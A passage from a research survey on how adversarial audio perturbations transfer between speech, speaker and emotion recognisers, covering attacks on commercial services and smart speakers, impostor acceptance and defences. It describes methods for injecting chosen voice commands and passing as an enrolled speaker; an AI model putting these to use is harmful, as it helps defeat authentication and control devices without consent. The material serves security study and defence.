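| FAAG | 5.0% → 27.5% | 20.5% → 41.0% | 10.5% → 42.0% | 15.0 → 13.1 | 2.71 → 1.92 |

With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the word error rate on Whisper rose from 51.4% to 77.1%. Each attack aimed at a chosen sentence, but these results are untargeted because a transcript counted as a success if more than half its characters differed from the original. Jin and colleagues leave the transfer of chosen sentences to future work.

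The added term improved transfer for the first two attacks without making the perturbation louder. But the recordings were already poor, and FAAG's perturbations became louder and worse in quality.

The benefit may also have a simpler explanation than shared features. The added term makes the recording resemble another spoken sentence, so the perturbation may contain traces of audible speech that would confuse any recogniser. Jin and colleagues found that the benefit shrank at deeper layers, which fits this explanation as well as their own. They could have tested the simpler explanation by mixing recording y into the original at the same SNR.

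The feature-vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also uses WavLM, but it alters the features directly and rebuilds the speech from them. The norm of the change is limited to 10% of the original feature vector's norm. Whisper small processes the rebuilt speech, and the attack adjusts the features over 50 steps to make the correct transcript less likely. Penalties discourage abrupt changes in the features between frames and excess energy above 6,000 Hz.

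On English speech, the attack raised the word error rate of Whisper small, the surrogate, from 4.8% to 75.4%. The rate was 53.0% on Whisper large and 39.8% on a recogniser built on HuBERT, close to the earlier figure of 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0. When the researchers removed only the part of the objective that causes errors, the word error rate was 6.6%, which suggests that the vocoder itself causes few errors. However, the 6.6% appears to come from the surrogate, and the other recognisers may make more errors on rebuilt speech.

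The result sounds much better than the recordings of Jin and colleagues. It scored 3.53 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 3.71 for the original speech. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips to be indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the altered clips had a word error rate of 5.5%.

### Whether the targets share pretraining with the surrogate

These results may depend on similarities between the models' training. The different sizes of Whisper were trained on largely the same recordings, so transfer from Whisper small to Whisper large is transfer between similarly trained models.

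HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are less closely related to Whisper, but the feature-vocoder attack also uses WavLM. WavLM's developers adopted HuBERT's method of predicting hidden stretches of speech, and all three models were trained at least partly on English audiobooks. Because of this related pretraining, a change that matters in WavLM's features may also matter to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which would fit the earlier finding of Olivier and colleagues.

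This objection applies less to Jin and colleagues' Whisper results. Whisper was trained on transcribed web audio, not through WavLM's prediction task, and the surrogate recogniser was DeepSpeech2. How the two commercial recognisers were trained is not public.

Neither study isolates the effect of pretraining. Researchers could do so by training two targets with the same architecture on the same transcribed speech, starting one from a self-supervised model and the other from random weights. If the attack were much weaker on the second target, shared pretraining would be a likely reason for the transfer.

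### Distorting speech by rule

A distortion with only one setting is unlikely to overfit to the surrogate. Gao, Yan and Dong (2022) borrowed three such distortions from voice privacy research in *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*. All three change the spectral envelope, the broad shape of the spectrum that distinguishes one vowel or voice from another.

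Vocal tract length normalisation stretches or compresses the frequency axis, as if the speaker had a shorter or longer vocal tract. Modulation spectrum smoothing evens out changes in the strength of each frequency over time. The McAdams transformation moves each formant by expressing its frequency as an angle θ, where π corresponds to half the sampling rate, and replacing θ with θ^α. At 16,000 samples per second and α = 0.8, a formant at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz and a formant at 3,500 Hz moves to about 3,280 Hz.

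Gao and colleagues tested the distortions on three networks that classify four emotions in IEMOCAP recordings. One combined convolutional and recurrent layers (CNN-LSTM), one represented speech as a graph (GCN), and the third was CNN-MAA, which Testa and colleagues also attacked. The table gives accuracy and, in the last column, the word error rate of a speech recogniser.

| Distortion | CNN-LSTM | GCN | CNN-MAA | Word error rate |
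|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 11.2% |
| Vocal tract length, 0.15 | 11.7% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 21.4% |
| McAdams, 0.80 | 9.8% | 10.5% | 8.7% | 17.5% |
| Modulation smoothing, 0.25 | 15.0% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 20.1% |

Gao and colleagues chose these settings after seeing how they affected the targets, but the other settings also caused large drops in accuracy.

The drops are suspiciously large. Random answers would be right about 25% of the time, so accuracies near 10% mean that the distortions made all three networks systematically wrong, which the paper does not explain. Even a McAdams setting of 0.95 reduced CNN-MAA's accuracy to 19.4%, although it moves a 500 Hz formant by only about 40 Hz and people's formants often differ by more than that. The processing alone did not cause this drop, because CNN-MAA still reached 76.0% at the neutral setting of 1.

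In the experiments of Testa and colleagues, spectral-envelope distortions did worse than the three tones, even on CNN-MAA, which is another reason for caution about Gao and colleagues' figures. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different training data and classes, and Testa and colleagues also required a correct transcript. But Gao and colleagues may have made an evaluation error, and their figures are weak evidence for how well spectral distortions work.

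### Removing weak components

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, describe an attack that removes parts of the speech instead of adding a sound. They hypothesise that speech and speaker recognisers rely on components that people do not need in order to understand speech. The attack splits the recording into components, for instance with a Fourier transform, discards the weakest ones and rebuilds the sound. It then checks the recogniser's output and adjusts the threshold for discarding.

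This search for a threshold normally takes fewer than 15 queries to the target. An attacker who can't query the target can choose the threshold on a surrogate instead. The surrogate then affects little more than how much of the recording is removed, since which components are weak depends on the recording. Abdullah and colleagues expect the altered speech to transfer because speech systems process the signal and extract features in similar ways, even if their networks differ.

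If the components discarded from a Fourier transform contain 1% of the speech's power, the SNR is 20 decibels. Such a small loss may still affect a classifier because many front ends take the logarithm of the energy in each band. Removing nearly all the energy from a very weak band barely changes the total power but sharply lowers the logarithm of that band's energy.

Abdullah and colleagues report error rates up to 100% after changing only a few frames, and report that the attack still worked after transmission over a mobile phone network. In a listening study, they found no statistically significant difference in how people perceived the original and altered recordings. Adding white noise did not produce the same results, which suggests that the choice of components matters.

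Chen and colleagues later tested how well this attack transfers to commercial speaker-recognition services, counting an attempt as successful only if the service accepted an impostor as an enrolled speaker. At most 7% of attempts succeeded, at SNRs of about 17 decibels. Removing weak components does not make a voice more like any particular speaker's. The attack was designed to stop a system from recognising a speaker, which the test did not measure.

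### Reach, audibility and size

The techniques differ in which models they connect and in how much they change the recording.

| Technique | Differences between models in the tests | How it sounds | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates with random changes (QFA2SR) | network, features, scoring and list of enrolled speakers | noisy speech, SNR about 11 decibels | limited to 0.02 per sample |
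| Added representation term (Jin and colleagues) | recogniser's network and training | poor quality, SNR 8 to 13 decibels | large for a perturbation |
| Feature vocoder (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*) | recogniser's network and output units, with possible links in pretraining | close to the original | small in the features, not limited in the waveform |
| Spectral-envelope distortion (Gao and colleagues) | three emotion networks with the same dataset and classes | probably an altered voice | one setting, but no limit on the waveform change |
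| Removing weak components (Abdullah and colleagues) | speech recognisers and speaker recognisers | no significant difference in their listening study | small if the removed components are weak |

QFA2SR has the broadest evidence of transfer when both the network and the features differ, but its perturbations are clearly louder than many of those in earlier sections. The evidence on emotion classifiers is much narrower. Gao and colleagues changed only the network, and the other techniques in the table have not yet been shown to transfer between classifiers with different lists of emotions.

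The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures it. If a vocoder shifts a steady tone by a quarter of a cycle, the tone sounds the same, but the difference between the two waveforms has twice the tone's power, which gives an SNR of −3 decibels. The feature-vocoder attack has no waveform budget, but its perturbation is small to a listener. It can therefore change the waveform far more than QFA2SR and still sound better.

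The choice of technique also depends on when the attacker has access to the speech. A vocoder, a spectral distortion or the removal of weak components must process the recording before it reaches the target, so these techniques don't suit someone speaking directly to a smart speaker. Combining surrogates works with noise prepared in advance, such as the three tones of Testa and colleagues. Their search could score each candidate on several emotion classifiers and give the bonus only for clips that mislead all of them, but the extra evaluations would slow the search.

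## How far transfer reaches into speech and speaker recognition

Some of the techniques above garbled the transcripts of commercial recognisers, and QFA2SR made commercial services accept impostors. It is much harder to make an unknown recogniser output a sentence the attacker has chosen, and the best-controlled experiment on this found no transfer.

### Near-identical copies of one recogniser

In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have made it easy. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings. The copies had the same architecture, settings and training clips, and differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. All of them reached a word error rate of about 8%.

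The researchers chose 98 test clips that every copy transcribed correctly and 11 target sentences, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps on each clip. One run could yield several successful versions. Some were quiet, and the surrogate only just transcribed them as the target sentence. Others were louder, and it transcribed them as the target with high confidence. Together the runs produced 17,243 perturbed clips.

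None of the adversarial examples made another copy of the model output the chosen sentence, which was not even among the other copies' ten most likely transcriptions. The result was the same for copies that also shared the surrogate's random seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, which do not repeat a training run exactly, so even copies with the same seed learned different decision boundaries.

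Projected gradient descent did no better. It produced about 300,000 clips, and the surrogate transcribed all of them as the chosen sentence with a confidence above 0.9. (The paper's total of 239,968 leaves out the clips for "open the door".) The attack could change each sample by up to 5%. If that means 5% of full scale, the perturbation could be only 6 decibels quieter than the kitchen command, so the failure was not due to a tight limit on its size.

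The 17,243 clips are weaker evidence than 17,243 independent attempts would be, because they come from at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 pairs of recording and sentence. Zero successes in 1,078 independent attempts would still put the true success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

Abdullah and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could by using the surrogate's second-choice transcription as the target. For a clip the surrogate transcribes as "Mary had a little lamb", the target might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With these targets, the quiet versions transferred 6.5% of the time and the loud ones 40%. With the surrogate's third choice as the target, the rates were 3.0% and 31%. The loud versions lie further past the surrogate's boundary, which also helped transfer in the image experiments of Tramèr and colleagues.

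Even these rates may overstate how well the attack transfers. Copies trained on the same speech probably rank similar transcriptions second, so any noise that makes the best transcription less likely may move the second one up. The second choice was among the target's ten most likely transcriptions 68% of the time, but it might have been there as often without a perturbation.

The experiment counted an attack as successful only if the copy transcribed the clip as the chosen sentence. Gibberish counted as a failure, so the zeros don't show that the other copies transcribed the clips correctly.

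### Any error and a chosen sentence

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a transformer recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues looked for the causes in a 2022 follow-up study. According to Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, that study analysed a recogniser for spoken commands and identified recurrent networks and vocabulary size among the factors that limit transfer. A larger vocabulary could plausibly limit transfer when the attacker wants a particular output, because each target word has more competitors.

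Olivier and Raj attacked recognisers trained on LibriSpeech with two separate aims. They used projected gradient descent, at an SNR of 25 decibels, to try to cause any error, and Carlini and Wagner's attack to try to produce one of three chosen sentences.

Some recognisers consist of an encoder that predicts characters directly from the sound. Others add a decoder, a second network that writes the text piece by piece. LSTMs are a kind of recurrent network. The last column of the table gives the WER against the chosen sentence, so 0% would be complete success and values near 100% mean that almost none of the sentence appeared in the transcript.

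| Surrogate | Target | Target's WER without attack | WER after the attack for any error | WER against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | the same encoder with a decoder | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer encoder | LSTM with decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| LSTM encoder | transformer with decoder | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
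| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |

In the first row, the surrogate and target share an entire encoder, but the surrogate predicts text directly and the target uses a decoder. Perturbations meant to cause any error at all ruined the target's transcripts, but when they were meant to produce a chosen sentence, almost none of that sentence appeared. In the next two rows, the recognisers are unrelated, and even the attack meant to cause any error did limited damage.

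The recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 were more vulnerable, and loudness does not explain the difference because the perturbations that transferred better were quieter. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the SNR averaged 23 decibels for the LSTM encoder and 32 to 35 decibels for the wav2vec models. The two base models started from the same pretrained weights, so they are related, much like the fine-tuned recognisers of Nafez and colleagues. The large model has its own weights and a different size, so transfer between it and a base model is better evidence of transfer between separately trained systems.

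Olivier and Raj conclude that the architecture and pretraining of wav2vec 2.0 encourage transfer, but another of their tests complicates this conclusion. They perturbed speech to move the features of the pretrained base model, without using any transcripts. At 30 decibels, the WER rose to 28.6% and 48.8% on the two recognisers built from that model, but only to 3.4% on the large model. At 20 decibels, the large model's WER was 10.0%, while the two LSTM recognisers, which had no such pretraining, reached about 23%. Sharing a pretraining method was evidently not enough for this attack to transfer well. The better transfer between base and large in the table may also require fine-tuning on the same transcribed speech.

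An average WER of 48.2% against the chosen sentence could mean that every clip contained about half the wanted words, or that half the clips contained all of them. Only the second would be useful to someone trying to open a door with a voice command.

### Why a chosen sentence is so much harder

To produce a chosen sentence, an attack must transfer on every part of it, as in the earlier example of 20 characters, whereas an untargeted attack needs only one error. Suppose a perturbation succeeds on each word of the five-word kitchen command 30% of the time, independently. It then has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of causing at least one wrong word, but only a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance of producing the attacker's word in all five places.

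An emotion classifier outputs only one label. If a perturbation changes that label 30% of the time and the errors fall evenly on the seven wrong emotions, it produces each of them 4.3% of the time. Because there is only one label to change, producing a chosen emotion is far easier than producing a chosen sentence, but causing any wrong emotion is harder than causing a single wrong word.

Real words are not independent. A decoder that gives likely sentences higher scores may correct one wrong sound, and an early error may cause errors in the words after it. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty at the level of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Recognisers often decode each phoneme together with its neighbours. If the perturbation moves two of three phonemes across the target's boundaries but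 not the third, the target may output an entirely different word.

The same arithmetic is a problem for the emotion-masking noise. At a 30% error rate per word, only 17% of five-word commands would be transcribed correctly. To keep 95% of them correct, the recogniser must get each word right 99% of the time. The noise must therefore transfer to emotion classifiers but not to the speech recogniser.

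### Overfitted perturbations or dissimilar models?

Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind QFA2SR) disputed the negative result in their 2021 survey. They argued that Abdullah and colleagues' perturbations were too specific to the surrogate, and that how robust a perturbation is may matter more than how similar the models are.

To test this, they used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech but added random noise while optimising, so that the perturbation had to work despite the noise. They also confined the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. The original audio was a two-second clip of a song. For each of ten commands, they ran 1,500 steps and saved 150 versions, one every ten steps. Five of the ten commands transferred.

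| Command | Versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also on Microsoft's service | SNR in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 | 4.9 to 12.2 |
| "How is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 | 5.1 to 6.2 |
| "Open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 | 5.3 to 8.5 |
| "Open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3.9 to 7.3 |
| "Turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 | 4.9 to 9.3 |

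For these five commands, 325 of the 439 versions worked on Microsoft's service, or 74%. "Turn off the light" almost always worked there but never on the next version of DeepSpeech, which presumably resembled the surrogate more. This supports the view that similarity between models does not by itself determine whether an attack transfers.

The percentages deserve little weight. The versions for each command are snapshots of a single run on one song clip, so the table amounts to five successes out of ten commands. A command also counted if it appeared among the service's five most likely transcriptions. On the service's website, only 244 of the 439 versions worked, including 3 of the 30 for "open the website". Counting the top five transcriptions does not explain the disagreement with Abdullah and colleagues, who found nothing even among the ten most likely.

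Loudness is a more likely explanation. At an SNR of 5 decibels, the perturbation has almost a third of the song's power, which is enough to carry much of the command as ordinary speech sounds. Chen and colleagues' observations on timing also fit this explanation. DeepSpeech could recognise "weather" when the perturbation squeezed the word into about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone could say it. In their examples, the perturbation's timing was closer to that of synthetic speech for one- and two-second clips than for four-second clips, and the two-second clips gave the best results.

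Like the attack that imitates the WavLM features of a spoken sentence, the perturbation may transfer partly because it contains audible speech. If people can recognize that speech as well as machines can, the attack would hardly be adversarial.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Perturbations that fail on a retrained copy of the same network have clearly overfit to the surrogate. Chen and colleagues showed that a chosen command can transfer if the attacker makes the perturbation more robust and much louder, but they did not show that an ordinary quiet perturbation would transfer.

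### Commercial transcription services in 2023

Guo and colleagues measured how often three earlier attacks worked on commercial transcription services. The first used DeepSpeech as its surrogate, the second used Google's Lingvo recogniser, and the third, CommanderSong, used the open-source system Kaldi. The Lingvo attack is designed to keep its perturbation inaudible to people, while CommanderSong hides a command in music.

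They also built two attacks that combine all three surrogates. One follows the gradient of a randomly chosen surrogate at each step, and the other averages the three gradients, giving less weight to large ones. The table shows how many of 20 clips each service transcribed as the chosen command. A dash means they did not test the service.

| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Baidu | Tencent | Microsoft | Average rate |
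|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech surrogate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Lingvo surrogate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.04 |
| CommanderSong | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.22 |
| Random choice of surrogate | 14 | 12 | 15 | – | – | 0.69 |
| Weighted average of surrogates | 8 | 14 | 13 | – | – | 0.59 |

(For the DeepSpeech attack on Baidu, the paper prints 2 out of 10, but its average requires 2 out of 20.)

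The averages cover different sets of services. On the three services that all five attacks share, the older attacks averaged 0.05, 0 and 0.23, so the new attacks' lead is slightly wider than in the table. The low rates of the first two older attacks fit Abdullah and colleagues' results. CommanderSong's success again coincides with louder perturbations, with a limit of about 4,000 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 2,000 for the other two.

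It is less clear that the new attacks succeeded because they used three surrogates. In a preliminary test with Kaldi as the only surrogate and the command "turn off the light", 5 of 60 attempts worked on Alibaba, iFlytek and Baidu. Setting a random half of the input numbers to zero at each step raised this to 36, and averaging the gradient over quieter copies of the clip raised it to 39. The best attack with three surrogates succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, only slightly more than either method achieved with Kaldi alone.

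In that preliminary test, Guo and colleagues sent the clip to the service every ten optimisation steps, 200 times by their account, and counted a success as soon as the service transcribed the command. An attacker without access to the target would have to guess when to stop. The results varied oddly with the random noise added during optimisation. A noise level of up to 4,000 steps gave 27 successes out of 60, 12,500 gave none, and 20,000 gave 35, but at 20,000 the noise completely covered the music.

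### From one speaker-recognition system to another

A speaker recognition system outputs a single decision rather than a sentence, so even a targeted attack has to get only one answer right. *Who is Real Bob?*, the 2019 paper that introduced the FakeBob attack, tested it on systems with five enrolled speakers. Like QFA2SR, FakeBob tries to make a stranger's voice pass as one chosen speaker.

At each step, FakeBob estimates the surrogate's gradient from the surrogate's scores for 50 slightly noisy copies of the recording. It can continue until the chosen speaker's score exceeds the acceptance threshold by a set margin. The surrogates were an i-vector system and a system based on Gaussian mixture models (GMM). Each cell gives the percentage of clips that the target accepted as the chosen speaker, then the percentage that it accepted as any enrolled speaker.

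| Target | GMM surrogate | i-vector surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The GMM system | same system | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| The i-vector system | 62.0 / 64.0 | same system |
| Five i-vector systems with one setting changed | 52.0–68.0 / 54.0–68.0 | 100 / 100 |
| i-vector system with other training speech | 48.0 / 48.0 | 67.5 / 67.5 |
| Another i-vector system | 38.0 / 40.0 | 72.5 / 75.0 |
| x-vector system | 34.0 / 42.0 | 40.0 / 41.7 |

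Perturbations made on the i-vector surrogate succeeded just as often against a target that differed in one setting, about a third less often against one trained on different speech, and 60% less often against a neural network. The two values in each cell are close, so most clips that fooled a target made it identify the clip as the chosen speaker. If the errors had been random, the targets would have attributed about a fifth of the accepted clips to that speaker.

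The 5% rate for attacks made on the i-vector system and tried on the GMM system is not evidence of transfer, because the GMM system accepted 11.2% of ordinary impostors without an attack. In the opposite direction, the 62% rate is far above the i-vector system's baseline of 7.9%.

A larger margin made attacks from the i-vector surrogate more successful against one of the targets with a changed setting, and the success rate reached 100% at a margin of 4.5. Abdullah and colleagues' high-confidence clips had the same advantage, but it was not enough for complete success.

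The perturbations were loud, with an average SNR of about 8 decibels, because the attack could change each sample by up to 0.05. In a listening test with clips made at a limit of 0.1, listeners reported noise in 84.8% of their answers.

The researchers also tried Microsoft's Azure service, which returned decisions but no scores. Using the GMM surrogate, they got the service to accept 26% of 100 clips as the chosen speaker and 41% as any enrolled speaker, at an SNR of 6.8 decibels. Doubling the perturbation limit raised the rates to 34% and 57% but lowered the SNR to 2.2 decibels.

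Azure's verification service, which requires speakers to say a set phrase, was much harder to fool. It returned "error, too noisy" for 190 of 200 clips and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports this as a 10% success rate, but the rate across all 200 clips is 0.5%.

### Training the surrogate on imitated speech

To build a surrogate that recognises a particular person, an attacker needs recordings of that person. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, Duan and Lu (2023) need only one short spoken sentence. They use voice conversion, which makes existing speech sound like another speaker, to produce more sentences in the person's voice. They train the surrogate on this "parrot speech", then use the surrogate to make the perturbations without sending anything to the target.

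The attack succeeded 45.8% to 80.8% of the time on open-source models that received the sound as a file. When the researchers played the clips to smart devices, including an Apple HomePod, an Amazon Echo and a Google Home, the rates were 47.9% to 58.3%. The attack worked even though the surrogate had learned the person's voice mostly from imitations.

An attacker who can imitate a voice could also play that imitation, the parrot speech, directly to the device. If the device would accept it, the perturbation's main advantage is that the clip need not sound like the person to someone in the room.

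### Speech privacy and language-model recognisers

More recently, *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses untargeted transfer to protect callers. It presents AudioShield, a program that alters speech before it enters a call so that an eavesdropper's recogniser transcribes it incorrectly while the other person still understands it. The program never contacts the eavesdropper's recogniser, and it must work on speech the caller has not yet produced.

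AudioShield passes the voice through an autoencoder, a network that compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds the sound from it. It adds a fixed perturbation to the code, so the change emerges as altered speech instead of a layer of noise. The researchers train the perturbation to make a surrogate recogniser output a chosen text, and to bring the code closer to that of speech containing that text. The chosen text is used only for training, and any wrong transcript from the target recogniser counts as a success.

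AudioShield's success rate was above 75% on four commercial services (Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba), two recognisers powered by large language models and one conventional neural recogniser. AdvDDoS, an earlier universal attack that adds noise to the waveform, did worse on all four services, by 5.5% on iFlytek and by about 28% on Google. AudioShield's success rate averaged 87.5% in real-time end-to-end tests and 69% when the researchers played the speech over the air.

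Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio using the target's own encoder. The results for the two language-model recognisers extend the evidence beyond that attack, but they concern the transcript, not the model's judgement of emotion.

The paper defines an untargeted attack as one that makes the recogniser produce any transcript other than the correct one. If the success rate follows this definition, one wrong word in a long sentence counts as a success, and an eavesdropper might still understand the call. Some of the errors may also come from rebuilding the speech, as with the feature-vocoder attack.

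### Which rates can be compared

The table lists the main results by what differed between surrogate and target, what the attacker wanted and how loud the perturbation was.

| Study | What differed | Aim | Loudness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | the training run | chosen sentence | low and high distortion | 0% |
| Abdullah and colleagues | the training run | surrogate's second or third choice | low and high distortion | 3% to 40% |
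| Olivier and Raj, unrelated models | architecture | any error | SNR 25 decibels | WER 14% and 34% |
| Olivier and Raj, wav2vec base and large | size and weights | any error | SNR 25 decibels | WER 37% and 46% |
| Chen and colleagues, Microsoft | the whole recogniser | chosen command in the top five | SNR 4 to 12 decibels | 22% to 96% for five of ten commands |
| Guo and colleagues, three surrogates | the whole recogniser | chosen command | no SNR in the comparison | 59% and 69% |
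| *Who is Real Bob?*, x-vector | type of system | chosen speaker | SNR about 8 decibels | 34% and 40% |
| *Who is Real Bob?*, Azure | the whole system | chosen speaker | SNR 6.8 decibels | 26% |
| Duan and Lu, smart devices | training speech and the whole system | mistaken identity | depends on playback and room | 48% to 58% |
| Jin and colleagues, AudioShield | the whole recogniser | any error | no limit on the waveform change | above 75% |

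Olivier and Raj's two rows are comparable because the corpus, attack and SNR were the same. It is also useful to compare Abdullah and colleagues' 0% with Chen and colleagues' results, since both teams started with the same attack on DeepSpeech. However, the audio, the loudness and the noise added during optimisation differed, so the comparison shows that chosen commands can transfer but not which change made them transfer.

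Most other comparisons are invalid because the rates measure different things. A WER of 34% may come from one wrong word in nearly every clip, which would be a success rate close to 100% by the strictest definition of an untargeted attack. AudioShield's 75% counts any error, whereas the three-surrogate attack's 69% counts only chosen commands, so the higher rate does not make AudioShield the stronger attack. For speaker recognition, the rate also depends on the target's threshold and on how often it accepts ordinary impostors.

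Results on commercial services may not hold for the current versions, because operators can replace a model without telling anyone. The rates for Azure are from 2019 and those for Baidu are from 2023.

None of these figures predicts how well a noise will hide emotion. AudioShield is the closest to the noise of Testa and colleagues, since both are universal, untargeted and made without access to the target model. But AudioShield is designed to cause transcription errors, which their noise must avoid.

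## Defences and what they do to transfer

A defender can't control the attacker's surrogate and may never learn what it was, so it can only change its own system by cleaning the recordings, choosing other features or training the classifier differently. To first order, a perturbation raises the target's loss by about ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ. Cleaning aims to reduce the perturbation's length ε, while new features or training can shorten the target's gradient g or increase the angle θ between it and the surrogate's gradient.

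### Cleaning the recording

Testa and colleagues tried three ways to clean recordings that contained their three-tone noise. Resampling changes the number of samples per second. Mel-spectrogram inversion computes a mel spectrogram and rebuilds the sound from it, which loses fine detail. The third method filters out everything within 10 Hz of each tone, so the operator must first find the tones' frequencies. The table gives the change in evasion success rate (ESR) in percentage points.

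| Target | ESR without defence | Resampling | Mel inversion | Filter around the tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Flair | 83.9% | 0.0 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| SEA | 67.5% | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| SEC | 68.6% | 0.0 | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| CNN-MAA | 68.0% | −0.1 | −0.5 | −7.6 |
| TDNN | 69.0% | −9.3 | −6.7 | −5.6 |
| ResNet | 65.6% | −1.8 | −5.1 | −5.6 |
| wav2vec | 35.8% | +8.4 | 0.0 | −8.2 |

No defence lowered the ESR by more than 9.3 points, and resampling raised it by 8.4 points on the wav2vec target. The smaller changes are weak evidence of any effect, because two measurements of the undefended ESR on that target differed by 5.4 points when they should have agreed.

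Resampling had little chance of working, because a rate just above 8,000 samples per second can reproduce any sound up to 4,000 Hz, the top of the tones' range. Mel inversion had a similar problem. Testa and colleagues point out that MFCCs are computed from the mel spectrum, so if computing that spectrum removed the tones, the noise would not have misled the MFCC classifiers. A defence can also raise the ESR by damaging the speech, because any resulting error counts as a success for the noise. Testa and colleagues explain the small rise on Data Flair this way. Data Flair normally uses 40 MFCCs, but the defence kept only 22.

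The filter should have done much better, but it left the ESR on Data Flair unchanged. An ideal filter of that width removes about 99.5% of the power of a steady two-second tone, a reduction of 23 decibels. This would raise the SNR of the kitchen command from 6 decibels to 29. Testa and colleagues blame the overlap between the tones and the speech, since the filter removes some of both. But three gaps of 20 Hz remove only 60 Hz from a range 3,900 Hz wide. Either these classifiers fail on speech with three tiny gaps in its spectrum, or the filter left much of the tones in place. Running the same filter on clean speech would have settled this, but Testa and colleagues report no such control.

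An operator could also try to subtract the tones. They last at least 2.5 seconds, so a smart speaker that keeps recording after a two-second command will capture them on their own. The operator could measure each tone's frequency, strength and phase in that part of the recording and subtract it from the whole, leaving no gap in the speech. Testa and colleagues argue that the operator cannot reverse the noise without knowing the original speech, but subtraction requires only the tones. They did not test this method.

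Cleaning has also had limited success with speech recognisers. Nafez and colleagues tested two methods on a fine-tuned version of Whisper medium, using perturbations made on the public model.

| Method | Polish WER, clean | Polish WER, attacked | Portuguese WER, clean | Portuguese WER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Speech denoiser | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
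| Diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |

The purifier, which uses a generative network to clean the recording, more than doubled the error rate on clean speech. The attack did not account for either method, so an attacker who placed the same defence in front of the surrogate would probably cause more errors.

### Training without the users' true labels

Adversarial training needs perturbed clips with correct labels. Testa and colleagues argue that the operator of an emotion classifier cannot use this defence against their noise, because the operator does not know the users' true emotions.

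However, an operator who has read the paper could get labels without the users. The operator could take a labelled public dataset such as RAVDESS, add random three-tone noises within the published ranges and keep the original labels. The noise differs between households, but the operator could also measure the tones in one household's recordings and add exactly those tones to the labelled speech.

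The noise has so few parameters that random examples could cover most of the possibilities. In a mel spectrogram with 64 bands up to 8,000 Hz, about 46 bands are centred within the tones' range, so three tones in different bands can occupy 46 · 45 · 44/6 = 15,180 sets of bands. Forty passes through the 1,440 RAVDESS clips, with new noise each time, would give 57,600 examples, or almost four per set. The tones also vary in volume and timing, but only within narrow ranges. It would be far harder to cover perturbations in which each of 32,000 samples can vary separately.

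Nobody seems to have published a test of this idea. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and Qadir, 2018) reports the closest experiment. They added quiet background noise from a café, a meeting and a station to speech, and tested a recurrent network that classified emotions as positive or negative. The noise raised its error rate from 31.7% to as much as 56.9% on one dataset, and from 43.6% to 66.9% on another. Training on clips with the same kinds of noise clearly reduced the errors, and adding more of these clips reduced them further. Training with generic random noise reduced the error rate by only 3 to 11 percentage points.

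This suggests that the operator needs noise of the right kind, which the published design provides. But the evidence is weak. An error rate of 43.6% on clean speech is not much better than tossing a coin, and Latif and colleagues used ordinary, unoptimised recorded noise. A household's three tones are chosen by a search, so they may exploit weaknesses that remain after training on random tones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* describes earlier work in which adversarial training helped emotion classifiers against optimised perturbations, but those perturbations came from gradients, not from a search over tones.

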